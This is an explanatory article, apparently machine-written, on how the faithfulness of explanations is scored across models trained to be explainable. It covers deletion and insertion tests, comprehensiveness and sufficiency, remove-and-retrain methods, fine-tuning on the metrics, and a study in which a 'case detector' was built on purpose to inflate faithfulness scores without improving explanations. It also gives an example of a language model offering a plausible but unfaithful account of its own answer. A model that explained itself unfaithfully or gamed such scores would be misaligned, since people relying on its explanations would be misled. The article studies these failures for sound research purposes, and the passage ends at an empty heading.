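# Comparing the quality of explanations across models trained to be explainable

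## What is compared when models are trained to be explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that studies why a model gave a particular output and how to explain this in terms people can follow. Most of the work starts with a model already trained only to predict well. A smaller body of work changes the training itself so that the model's predictions are easier to explain. Researchers who do this usually support their method by scoring the explanations of the new model and an ordinary one, and reporting that the new model scores better.

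In a hypothetical comparison, two image classifiers are equally accurate on the same photographs, but only one was trained to be explainable. Each comes with a method for ranking the pixels of a photograph by how much they mattered to the prediction. A tester starts from a blank image, puts the pixels back in that order, and averages the classifier's confidence in its original answer along the way. The explainable classifier scores 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.3, and by convention higher is better. Such a situation is normal. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists an accuracy of 76.12% on the ImageNet photo collection for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 75.88% for a variant with an explainable design. It also reports that explanations from explainable models were more correct than those from standard models.

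The classifier with 0.6 may have better explanations, perhaps twice as good, but the score could also have another cause, because its developers changed the classifier that the explanations describe. A classifier that relies on one small patch of the image would also reach high confidence early, as long as the ranking put that patch first, even if the rest of the ranking were nonsense.

### The basic terms

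The model is the system whose predictions someone wants to explain. The explainer produces the explanation, and it can be a separate program or a component of the model. The explanation is often an attribution, which gives each part of the input, or each concept inside the model, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. A heat map shows an attribution as colours over a photograph. Explainability training means any architecture, loss term or training data that developers choose so that people can explain the model's predictions.

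A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that wasn't designed to provide one. LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc explainers, divides a photograph into patches, makes many copies with random patches blanked out, records the model's confidence on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each patch's coefficient in that formula is its attribution. LIME doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works on almost any model, but the linear formula is only an approximation and may be a poor one.

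An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and is asked whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. The model answers "helpful", but if the input says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it answers "take credit". Only that word changed, so a faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention it. If the model instead writes that ambitious people often take on extra work, most readers would find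 the explanation sensible but wouldn't learn why the answer changed.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, will take that reason to be the real basis of the prediction. They also argue that people cannot grade an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test explanations against the model's behaviour, which produces scores like the 0.6.

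### Six ways to train for explainability

The oldest approach restricts the architecture to computations that people can read. In an additive model the output is a sum, f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …, with a separate learned curve for each feature, so a feature's contribution is the value of its curve. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) groups B-cos networks with additive models. The layers of a B-cos network respond weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the layer's weights. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with the evidence for the class, and the computation for any one input reduces to a linear map, which serves as the explanation. However, the restriction often covers only part of a model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives attention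 as an example. Attention is a weighted sum whose weights look like a measure of each word's importance, but in the classic versions a recurrent network has already mixed the words together before the weights apply. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing.

Another design selects part of the input and classifies from that part alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) built one network that picks words from a beer review as the explanation and a second that predicts the rating from those words. The networks train together without labels for the right words, using a single loss that adds the error in the rating to penalties for each word picked and for scattering the picks. The argument for faithfulness, which *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) restates,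 is that the classifier receives only the selected words, so they must be responsible for its answer. The main result in the 2016 paper, however, measures agreement with people, which bears on plausibility more than on faithfulness. The best version picked 14% of the words when it predicted the rating for a beer's appearance, and 96.3% of its picks fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance.

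A concept bottleneck lets the input affect the prediction only through concepts that people have names for. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which one function turns the input into concepts such as "bone spurs", and another turns those concepts into a grade of arthritis. A fixed list of concepts leaves things out, so some later designs add a side channel for whatever the list misses. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, with a library of over 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each candidate word is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that belongs to none of them.

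Developers can also leave the architecture alone and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023) takes a trained network and trains it further with two extra loss terms. One rewards high confidence when only the most important pixels are present, and the other rewards a drop in confidence when those pixels are removed. To compute these terms, the method runs an ordinary explainer at each step (LIME, a similar method, or Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from an internal layer of the network). The training signal then passes back through the explainer, whose formula stays fixed, and moves the network's weights towards values that make that explainer score well on these two measures.

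Training on masked inputs began as a way to fix the tests used to score explanations. Many of these tests hide words or pixels, but ordinary models have rarely been trained on inputs with large parts missing. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, leave half of each training batch intact and mask the rest, hiding anywhere from none to all of the words in a text. Their main aim was to build a model on which tests that hide words would be valid, but explainers that themselves work by masking words also became consistently more faithful, as did some that use gradients.

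Finally, a language model can learn to explain its answers in words. Cheah and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the answer changes. The model earns the reward if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't. On two eight-billion-parameter models, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. Improvements in faithfulness depend on what the model is trained on. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), the faithfulness scores of 13-billion-parameter models rose by 0.094 to 0.292 after training on example explanations that matched the models'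 own predictions. Training on the correct answers to the task often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them.

### What goes into a score

Write f for the model and e for the explainer. The explanation of an input x is then e(x, f), because the explainer needs both. The tester also needs a collection of inputs, D, and a set C of allowed changes to them, such as replacing pixels with grey. Given a scoring rule q, which checks an explanation against the model's behaviour under those changes, the score is

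S(f, e, D, C) = the average, over all x in D, of q(e(x, f), f, x, C).

The result of a comparison depends on the data chosen. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that in North America, but not in Australia, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably skip special cases like marsupials. The result also depends on which changes to the input are allowed. The experiment in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) scored over 15 explainers on one ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 photographs, and varied only the baseline value that replaces each deleted pixel, such as noise, a single colour or a local average. The ranking of the explainers was highly sensitive to that choice.

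Comparing LIME with Grad-CAM on a single network varies only e and keeps f, D and C fixed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight scoring rules in this setting. When they rewrite a rule in their common notation, they require the new version to rank explanations of the same output as the original does, but the scores may stretch or shift by an amount that depends on the model and the input. This doesn't affect comparisons on one model, but it can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that, on one photograph, the 0.6 comes from a classifier with a confidence of 0.95 in the full image, and the 0.3 from one with a confidence of 0.40. Dividing each score by that confidence doesn't change how explainers rank on either classifier, but the scores become 0.63 and 0.75, so the ordinary classifier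 now scores higher. Hesse and colleagues object to comparing models by step-by-step deletion for the similar reason that a change in a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, can by itself change the score.

A comparison of models trained to be explainable varies the model, f, which appears twice in the formula. The model helps produce the explanation and also supplies the behaviour that the explanation has to match, so changing f changes both.

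| Comparison | Model | Explanations | Data and allowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Grad-CAM on one network | same | different explainers | same |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 and its B-cos variant, each with its own explainer | different | different explainers | same |
| Ordinary network and one trained on the extra loss terms, both with Grad-CAM | different | same formula, new heat maps | same |
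| Ordinary language model and one trained on masked text, both with the same explainer | different | same formula, new attributions | same mask, familiar to only one model |
| Two language models that explain themselves | different | each model is its own explainer | a separate test set for each model |

Cheah and colleagues built a new test set for every combination of model and source dataset (last row), because an insertion that influences one model may be only noise to another.

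### Three readings of a higher score

If the 0.6 and the 0.3 are on a common scale, the explainable classifier may have the better explainer, with heat maps that show more accurately what produced the prediction. Most people would interpret the score this way. If they are right, and the explainer can run on other networks, it should explain those well too.

Training may instead make the classifier easier to explain. If its answers depend on a few pixels whose effects simply add up, even a crude explainer will describe it well, and other explainers should benefit from the same training. *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (Madsen, 2024) reports a result consistent with this. The faithfulness of explainers ordinarily varied with the model and the task, but after masked training the same explainers were consistently faithful on the same datasets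 and with the same base model. However, masked training also made the removal test more reliable, so some of those explainers may already have been better than the earlier tests suggested. A model that is easier to explain would still help someone who has to rely on its explanations, but the improvement would come from the model rather than the explainer.

The remaining possibility is co-adaptation, where part of the score depends on evaluating the model with the same explainer or test used in training. Lei and colleagues train their two networks to work well together, and Yoshikawa and Iwata train their network on versions of the scores they later report. That part of the score would disappear if the model were evaluated with an explainer or metric that was not used in training.

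An explainer can also suit a particular model for reasons unrelated to a test. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internals did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them, and accuracy rose with the similarity between the explaining model and the explained one. The paper calls this privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes that it amounts to introspection, arguing that a model already works in its own internal representations, while a different model must first learn to translate them. On both accounts, the advantage depends on the pairing, so some of it would be lost if either model were replaced.

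All three could contribute to the same 0.6. The tester has one score for each classifier, measured with its own explainer, and would need at least the scores with the explainers swapped to begin separating the three contributions.

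## What do deletion and insertion scores measure?

The two hypothetical classifiers' scores of 0.6 and 0.3 are insertion scores. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced insertion and its counterpart, deletion. Researchers at the time often judged a heat map by whether it highlighted the object a person had outlined. Petsiuk and colleagues argued that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A heat map that correctly marked the road would then lose points because the road lies outside the outline. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem by testing the heat map's ranking of pixels on the classifier itself.

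For deletion, a tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a baseline value, such as grey, and records the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted. The tester then replaces more pixels in order of rank and records the confidence each time. For insertion, the tester starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If f is the confidence in the original prediction and S is the number of steps, the formulas that Yoshikawa and Iwata use amount to

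Deletion = the average, over s = 1, …, S, of f(x without its top s features)

Insertion = the average, over s = 1, …, S, of f(only the top s features of x).

With a good ranking, confidence should fall early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Both scores lie between 0 and 1 and depend on where the tester stops. Testers usually go through the whole image, but Yoshikawa and Iwata cite studies that stopped after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heat maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, because a spread-out map brings in secondary evidence sooner.

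### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed similar scores for text, which measure how far the confidence moves from its original value. Let c be the model's confidence in its prediction for the full text, a its confidence when it sees only the highlighted words, and b its confidence when it sees only the other words. Then

comprehensiveness = c − b

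sufficiency = a − c.

DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency as c − a, so lower is better. The version above comes from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which reverses the sign so that higher is better for both scores. In that paper's example, a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review. Without the highlighted words, its confidence is 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If an explainer gives every word a number instead of highlighting a few, DeYoung and colleagues calculate both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

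Adding the two scores gives (c − b) + (a − c) = a − b. The original confidence, c, cancels out, and since a and b are probabilities, the sum can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model assigns its answer a probability of 1 when given only the highlighted words and 0 when given only the remaining words.

Each score on its own does depend on c. Comprehensiveness can't be higher than c, and sufficiency can't be higher than 1 − c. For a model with a confidence of 0.95, the limits are 0.95 on comprehensiveness and 0.05 on sufficiency. For a model with a confidence of 0.55, they are 0.55 and 0.45. If training makes a model more confident and changes nothing else, the limit on comprehensiveness rises and the limit on sufficiency falls.

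DeYoung and colleagues knew that their scores depend on the model, and they also reported the scores of random rankings for comparison. On their version of sufficiency, where lower is better, LIME beat random rankings by almost the same margin on two models, even though its own scores on them were far apart. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored 0.389 and random rankings scored 0.487, a difference of 0.098. For a model that checks factual claims, LIME scored 0.014 and random rankings scored 0.122, a difference of 0.108.

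### One explanation, three levels of confidence

A small calculation shows how much a model's confidence alone can affect deletion and insertion scores. A two-class classifier typically computes a number called the logit and converts it to a confidence with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and all positive logits give the same decision.

Suppose that four features add 2, 1, 1 and 0 to the logit, and that the explanation ranks them correctly. The full input has a logit of 4 and a confidence of 0.982. Deleting the features one at a time, in ranked order, leaves logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, or confidences of 0.881, 0.731, 0.5 and 0.5. The average of these confidences, 0.653, is the deletion score. Inserting the features in the same order gives logits of 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the average confidence, 0.949, is the insertion score.

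Multiplying the logit by 0.5 or by 3 produces two more models that make the same decisions as the original. Each feature still contributes the same share of the total, so the explanation is just as correct.

| | Logit × 0.5 | Logit × 1 | Logit × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the full input | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | **0.588** | 0.653 | 0.738 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.828 | 0.949 | **0.999** |
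| Comprehensiveness, averaged over the four steps (higher is better) | 0.292 | **0.329** | 0.262 |

The most confident model has the worst deletion score and the best insertion score. Removing its most important feature lowers its logit from 12 to 6, which still gives a confidence of 0.998, barely lower than before. Comprehensiveness, which subtracts the deletion score from the original confidence, is highest for the middle model. Each of these three standard scores therefore ranks a different model first, even though the models' explanations are equally good.

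This also happens in practice. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested whether heat maps for deepfake detection are more faithful where detection works well, using fakes from 20 generators. Where detection worked well, the confidence was already close to 1, and deletion curves ranked the cases in the opposite order to every other measure. Biswas switched to a measure that doesn't depend on the level of confidence, which was the rank correlation between each patch's importance and the effect of removing that patch alone. On that measure, faithfulness rose with detection ability (correlation 0.94).

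Besides a model's confidence, the number of features it relies on affects the scores. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compare two linear models that both output exactly 1.0 for the same input. The four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. The attributions are exact in both cases, but average comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies on fewer features. Relying on few features may be good, but it is a property of the model, and Edin and colleagues argue that it should be measured separately. The scores also depend on how features combine. If either of two features is enough for the model's answer, removing the first one has no effect, and even the best possible ranking gets a poor comprehensiveness score.

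This is a serious problem for explainability training, because penalties on the number of selected words, or rewards for high confidence on a few pixels, are meant to change these very properties. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared such scores across models. Several did so to show that a training method or an architecture had improved explanations.

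### Attempts to put models on one scale

An early remedy was to compare models only on high-confidence predictions. Hesse and colleagues describe a study by Böhle and colleagues that used only the 250 images classified correctly and with the most confidence, and object that these images may not be representative. They are likely to be easy ones, while someone who needs an explanation is often looking at a hard case. If the 250 are chosen separately for each model, the models are also compared on different images. High confidence doesn't put the models' scores on the same scale either. In the example above, confidences of 0.982 and 1.000 are both very high, yet the deletion scores are 0.653 and 0.738.

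Another approach is to divide the score by the confidence the model loses when the whole input is zeroed out. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) does this with a version of comprehensiveness that Carton and colleagues proposed for fairer comparisons across models. In the four-feature example, confidence on a blank input is 0.5, so the corrected scores are 0.768, 0.683 and 0.525. The scores are still far apart, and the least confident model now has the best one.

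Edin and colleagues go further and compute the limits for each model and each input. They search for the order of removal that gives the highest possible average drop in confidence and the order that gives the lowest, and then report

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but mediocre for the second. Normalising changed the ranking of models considerably. On news articles, the rank correlation between the models' order before and after normalising was 0.25 for comprehensiveness, where 1 would mean no change. The ranking of explainers on any one model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across the five datasets. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when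 comparing two copies of the same network trained from different random starting points.

The drawback is that the search takes a lot of computation. An exact search has to try every order of the words, which means over three million orders for ten words. An approximate search on a small language model takes about a minute for a hundred-word text and ten minutes for 512 word pieces. The news articles also needed a search 200 times as wide as the other datasets did.

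Normalising gives all three models in the four-feature example a perfect 1, as it should. But it only makes the best and worst possible scores the same across models. If the explanation wrongly swaps the top two features, the normalised scores are 0.850, 0.898 and 0.996, so the same mistake barely lowers the most confident model's score. Comparisons usually involve imperfect explanations, so they would still favour that model.

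Using logits instead of probabilities removes this distortion. If the tester divides each drop in the logit by the original logit, the three models get the same score for any ranking, right or wrong. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this approach for language models that write out their reasoning. The method corrupts one reasoning step and measures how much of its lead the correct answer's logit loses. To make models comparable, it scales that lead by the typical spread of the model's logits across its vocabulary and reports the loss as a proportion of the original lead. However, the two linear models of Edin and colleagues scored 0.75 and 0.90 without any conversion to probabilities, so logits don't correct for differences in how many features a model uses. I know of no correction that handles both problems.

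### Inputs the model has never seen

All of these corrections assume that the model's confidence on a damaged input reflects the evidence left in it. But a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is out of distribution for most classifiers, so confidence may drop only because the picture is strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

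The effect can be strong enough that bad explanations score highest. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) studied models that take graphs as input, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. They scored explanations by how little the prediction changed when the model was given only the highlighted links. They also scored two rankings that should do badly, a random one and one that reversed the known answer. The reversed ranking scored well above everything else on one dataset, and the random ranking scored highest on another. With toxic molecules, the model treated the part responsible for the toxicity, on its own, as more like a harmless molecule. The reversed ranking could conceivably be right if the model relied on something that people consider irrelevant, but a random ranking shouldn't win whatever the model relied on.

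Zhao and Aletras ran a similar check on text. They counted how often a real explainer's ranking scored better than a random one for the same text. It did so in 39% of cases under normalised comprehensiveness and 35% under normalised sufficiency, although ties would count as failures. They also tried a gentler form of removal, which blanks out a random part of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's attribution. This raised the figures to 53% and 46%, which are still not reassuring.

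The choice of baseline value can make the problem better or worse. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they paint the pixels a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from the images the model was trained on.

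When explainers are compared on one network, the network's sensitivity to missing pixels is the same for all of them. Two networks can differ in this sensitivity, and training on masked inputs changes it directly. Hesse and colleagues further trained ordinary image networks with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. They then deleted from each test image the patch whose removal reduced accuracy most. A ResNet-50's accuracy on these damaged images was 41.94% before the extra training and 53.97% after, while its accuracy on intact images hardly changed. The deletion therefore lowered its accuracy by 34 percentage points before the extra training and 23 after. For the B-cos version of the network, the drop was 42 points before and 38 after.

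That measurement involved no explainer, but a difference of this kind would directly affect a deletion score. If a network handles missing patches well, its confidence falls more slowly as patches are removed, which tends to make its deletion score worse and its insertion score better. A fragile network may look well explained on deletion because removing almost anything lowers its confidence. The same applies to the language models that Madsen and colleagues trained on masked text. It applies even more to a network trained on the scores themselves, because its training uses the same kind of inputs as the test.

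### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester runs an explainer on every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked pixels in each with an average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the new network's accuracy is low, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the image lacked, and the explainer gets a good score. The new network has seen damaged images throughout its training, so their unfamiliarity no longer lowers its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular explainers did no better than a random choice of pixels. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Testing 18 explainers on three photo collections required 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained for each setting.

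A larger problem is that the tester never examines the network being explained. Hesse and colleagues point out that each explainer produces its own modified dataset and therefore its own new network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes but consider the results meaningful, because a drop in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original network.

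Retraining can also hide a model's dependence on features, as the ROAR paper's own demonstration shows. It used data with 16 features that all contained the same random noise, only four of which also contained the signal. When the 12 signal-free features were removed first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. The original model did depend on those features, although the paper treats the early fall as a false alarm. A linear model fitted to such data gives them weight because it can use them to subtract the shared noise, and the retrained models learned to manage without them. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining data would be enough for some network, rather than what the original network used.

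Retraining defeats much of the purpose of testing a model trained to be explainable, because the score then describes a network that nobody intends to use. The tester must either leave out the explainability training or repeat it on damaged images.

Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the mask. If an explainer marks exactly the pixels that make up a bird, painting them grey leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn to recognise birds by the hole, so its accuracy stays high and a good explainer gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. As *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it, ROAD fills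 the holes with noisy estimates of the missing pixels, so that the model can't detect where the mask was. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD results alongside insertion and deletion because the standard tests can leak information. It uses the ROAD results to compare explainers on each of three classifiers, not to compare the classifiers.

The shape of the mask can distort the scores even without leakage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds without using any model to choose them. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle, which ROAR would therefore rate as a far better explanation. They then blurred the heat maps of real explainers. Blurring can't add information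 about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

They also prove that a ROAR score can improve while the explanation loses all of its information about the model. In their construction, the input has two features, and only the first determines the label. The original attribution shows which feature a given model relies on. The altered attribution ranks the first feature higher for every model, so it no longer shows this. It still gets the better score, because removing the first feature always removes the information that determines the label. If explainability training makes a network's heat maps smoother, its ROAR and ROAD scores could improve in the same way, without the maps becoming more informative about the network.

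## Can training raise the scores without improving the explanations?

Developers can train a network directly on deletion, insertion and similar scores, but a higher score is then harder to interpret. In 2023, Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned image classifiers on insertion and deletion, and argued that the explanations became more faithful. The same year, Hsia and colleagues raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving its explanations, just by changing how it responds to masked text. Both papers used networks that are very small by 2026 standards. More recent studies have measured how explanation training affects a model's behaviour as well as its scores.

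### Fine-tuning a network on insertion and deletion

Yoshikawa and Iwata call their method ID-ExpO. The standard tests are hard to train on because each pixel is either visible or replaced. A tiny change in a pixel's attribution usually leaves the same pixels visible, so it gives gradient-based training nothing to work with. ID-ExpO therefore uses soft masks, which blend each pixel with the background. For insertion, a pixel with value x becomes

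r·x + (1 − r)·b, where r = 1/(1 + e^(−T(φ − t))).

Here b is the background value, φ is the pixel's attribution, t is the cut-off for the top s pixels, and T sets how sharp the mask is. A pixel well above the cut-off barely changes, one exactly at the cut-off becomes half background, and one well below it becomes almost all background. For deletion, x and b swap places.

The fine-tuning then minimises

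loss = classification error − λ1 · average of log f(inserted) + λ2 · average of log [f(deleted)/f(x)] + λ3 · (squared size of the attributions),

where f is the network's confidence in the correct class and the λs are weights that the developer chooses. The last term stops the attributions from growing without limit.

At each step, the soft masks turn the explainer's current heat map into partly erased images, and the network classifies them. Training changes only the network's weights, which can lower the loss in two ways. The heat map can change so that it ranks the pixels better, or the network's confidence on partly erased images can change while the heat map stays the same, so a lower loss doesn't show which happened.

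For the image experiments, Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, two collections of small photographs in ten classes. They used either LIME or Grad-CAM as the explainer, and compared ID-ExpO with ordinary fine-tuning and two earlier explanation-based losses. One keeps predictions stable when patches disappear, and the other pushes the network towards LIME's linear formula. They computed the scores over the top 30% or 50% of pixels.

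ID-ExpO had the best insertion and deletion scores in every setting except Grad-CAM on STL-10. When the loss covered 50% of the pixels, its accuracy was similar to or slightly lower than that of the other methods. At 30% the accuracy fell, and Yoshikawa and Iwata concluded that they had forced the network to rely on too little of the image.

They also compared the two Grad-CAM scores of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning, which does not train explanations, improved both scores for 34.6% of the images and worsened both for 11.1%. ID-ExpO improved both for 57.8%, 23 percentage points more, and worsened both for 6.9%. The two scores did not move in the same direction for the remaining 35.3% of images with ID-ExpO.

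Another comparison used a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained adversarially, on images with small changes designed to fool it. Earlier work had suggested that such training makes some gradient-based explanations more faithful. This network scored 0.282 on insertion and 0.433 on deletion with Grad-CAM, and 0.456 and 0.222 with LIME. ID-ExpO did much better on insertion and equally well or better on deletion. This favours ID-ExpO, but only the ID-ExpO network had been trained on these scores. The adversarially trained network may also be less confident, which would fit a larger gap on insertion than on deletion.

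### The case that the improvement is real

Yoshikawa and Iwata considered whether the network had merely adapted to the tests, and they give two reasons for thinking it hadn't. The simpler one is that an ordinary network may lose confidence whichever pixels the tester removes, which they argue unfairly inflates its scores. A network trained with ID-ExpO gets used to masked images, so it lacks this advantage, but it still scored better.

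The argument works for deletion, but the same fragility lowers insertion scores. ID-ExpO also does more than get a network used to missing pixels. Its deletion term rewards the network for losing confidence when the top-ranked pixels are removed, whereas training on random masks teaches it to stay confident.

Yoshikawa and Iwata's other reason is that a score they hadn't trained on also rose. To compute this score, sensitivity-n, they randomly removed four patches at a time (n = 4), added up the patches' attributions, and measured how well this sum correlated with the drop in the model's confidence. ID-ExpO improved the correlation on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, while the two earlier explanation-based losses didn't improve it consistently.

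This is useful evidence because a simple rescaling of the network's output can't explain the improvement. A correlation doesn't change if every drop in confidence doubles. The patches are also random, so a special reaction to missing top-ranked patches wouldn't be enough to produce the improvement.

However, sensitivity-n is still closely related to the scores used in training, because it also hides patches and records the drop in confidence. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) analysed ten faithfulness metrics of this kind, including deletion, insertion and a close relative of sensitivity-n. They assume that one set of attributions gives the best possible correlation for every choice of removed features, and prove that ranking features by those attributions then also gives the best possible deletion and insertion scores. That assumption is strong when features interact, but the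 proof shows that these metrics don't provide independent evidence. Guo and colleagues use the result to train an explainer while keeping the model fixed, so the model can't adapt to the test.

Two features of the ID-ExpO experiment also limit what it can show. Yoshikawa and Iwata chose the learning rate, the loss weights and the moment to stop training by a validation score equal to

2 · accuracy + insertion + (1 − deletion).

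They applied this rule to every method and kept the test images separate. But they had used the two reported metrics to help select the networks, so only the images were new. They also evaluated each network with the same explainer used to fine-tune it, and they report no scores for a network fine-tuned with LIME and explained by Grad-CAM, or the reverse.

### Changing only the response to masked text

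Hsia and colleagues set out to raise the scores without improving the explanations. They started with an ordinary text classifier and an explainer that highlights the top 10% of words. They then trained a second network, a "case detector", to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or is missing them. For the two incomplete cases, the detector also predicts which label the explanation was for.

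The system sends a complete text to the original classifier. For the label "positive", it reports a confidence of 1 if the detector finds only the highlighted words, and 0 if the detector finds a text with those words removed. These responses earn the best possible sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

On a collection of film reviews, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 92.4 both before and after. The explanations also stayed the same, but their scores changed dramatically:

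| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random choice of words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Integrated gradients is an explainer that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. With the detector, random highlights scored 0.77, about twice LIME's 0.37 on the unaltered classifier. The random highlights were not faithful, since the words were chosen independently of the classifier. On a set of yes/no questions, LIME's sum rose from 0.16 to 1.00, the maximum.

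Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness because it had more room to rise. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average after losing the highlighted words, while the altered system was 1.6% confident. With only the highlighted words, the original was already 85.8% confident. The trick lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points on two other datasets, presumably because the detector sometimes mistook a complete text for a masked one, but a drop that small would be easy to overlook.

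Hsia and colleagues present this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Schuff, Adel and colleagues had already applied the law to explanations in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022). They studied ten systems from a leaderboard for answering questions and picking out the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard's scores correlated poorly with people's ratings and became less informative the more often researchers used them. Those scores measure agreement with human annotators, so the study is about plausibility. Hsia and colleagues showed that scores meant to measure faithfulness are vulnerable too.

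Hsia and colleagues think a determined effort to score well on a benchmark should produce the improvement people wanted. They don't conclude that optimising a metric is wrong. Researchers spent years trying to lower the error rate on ImageNet, and they had to build better vision systems to do it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fail this test because there is a much easier way to score well than improving the explanations.

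### Why the score can't tell the two cases apart

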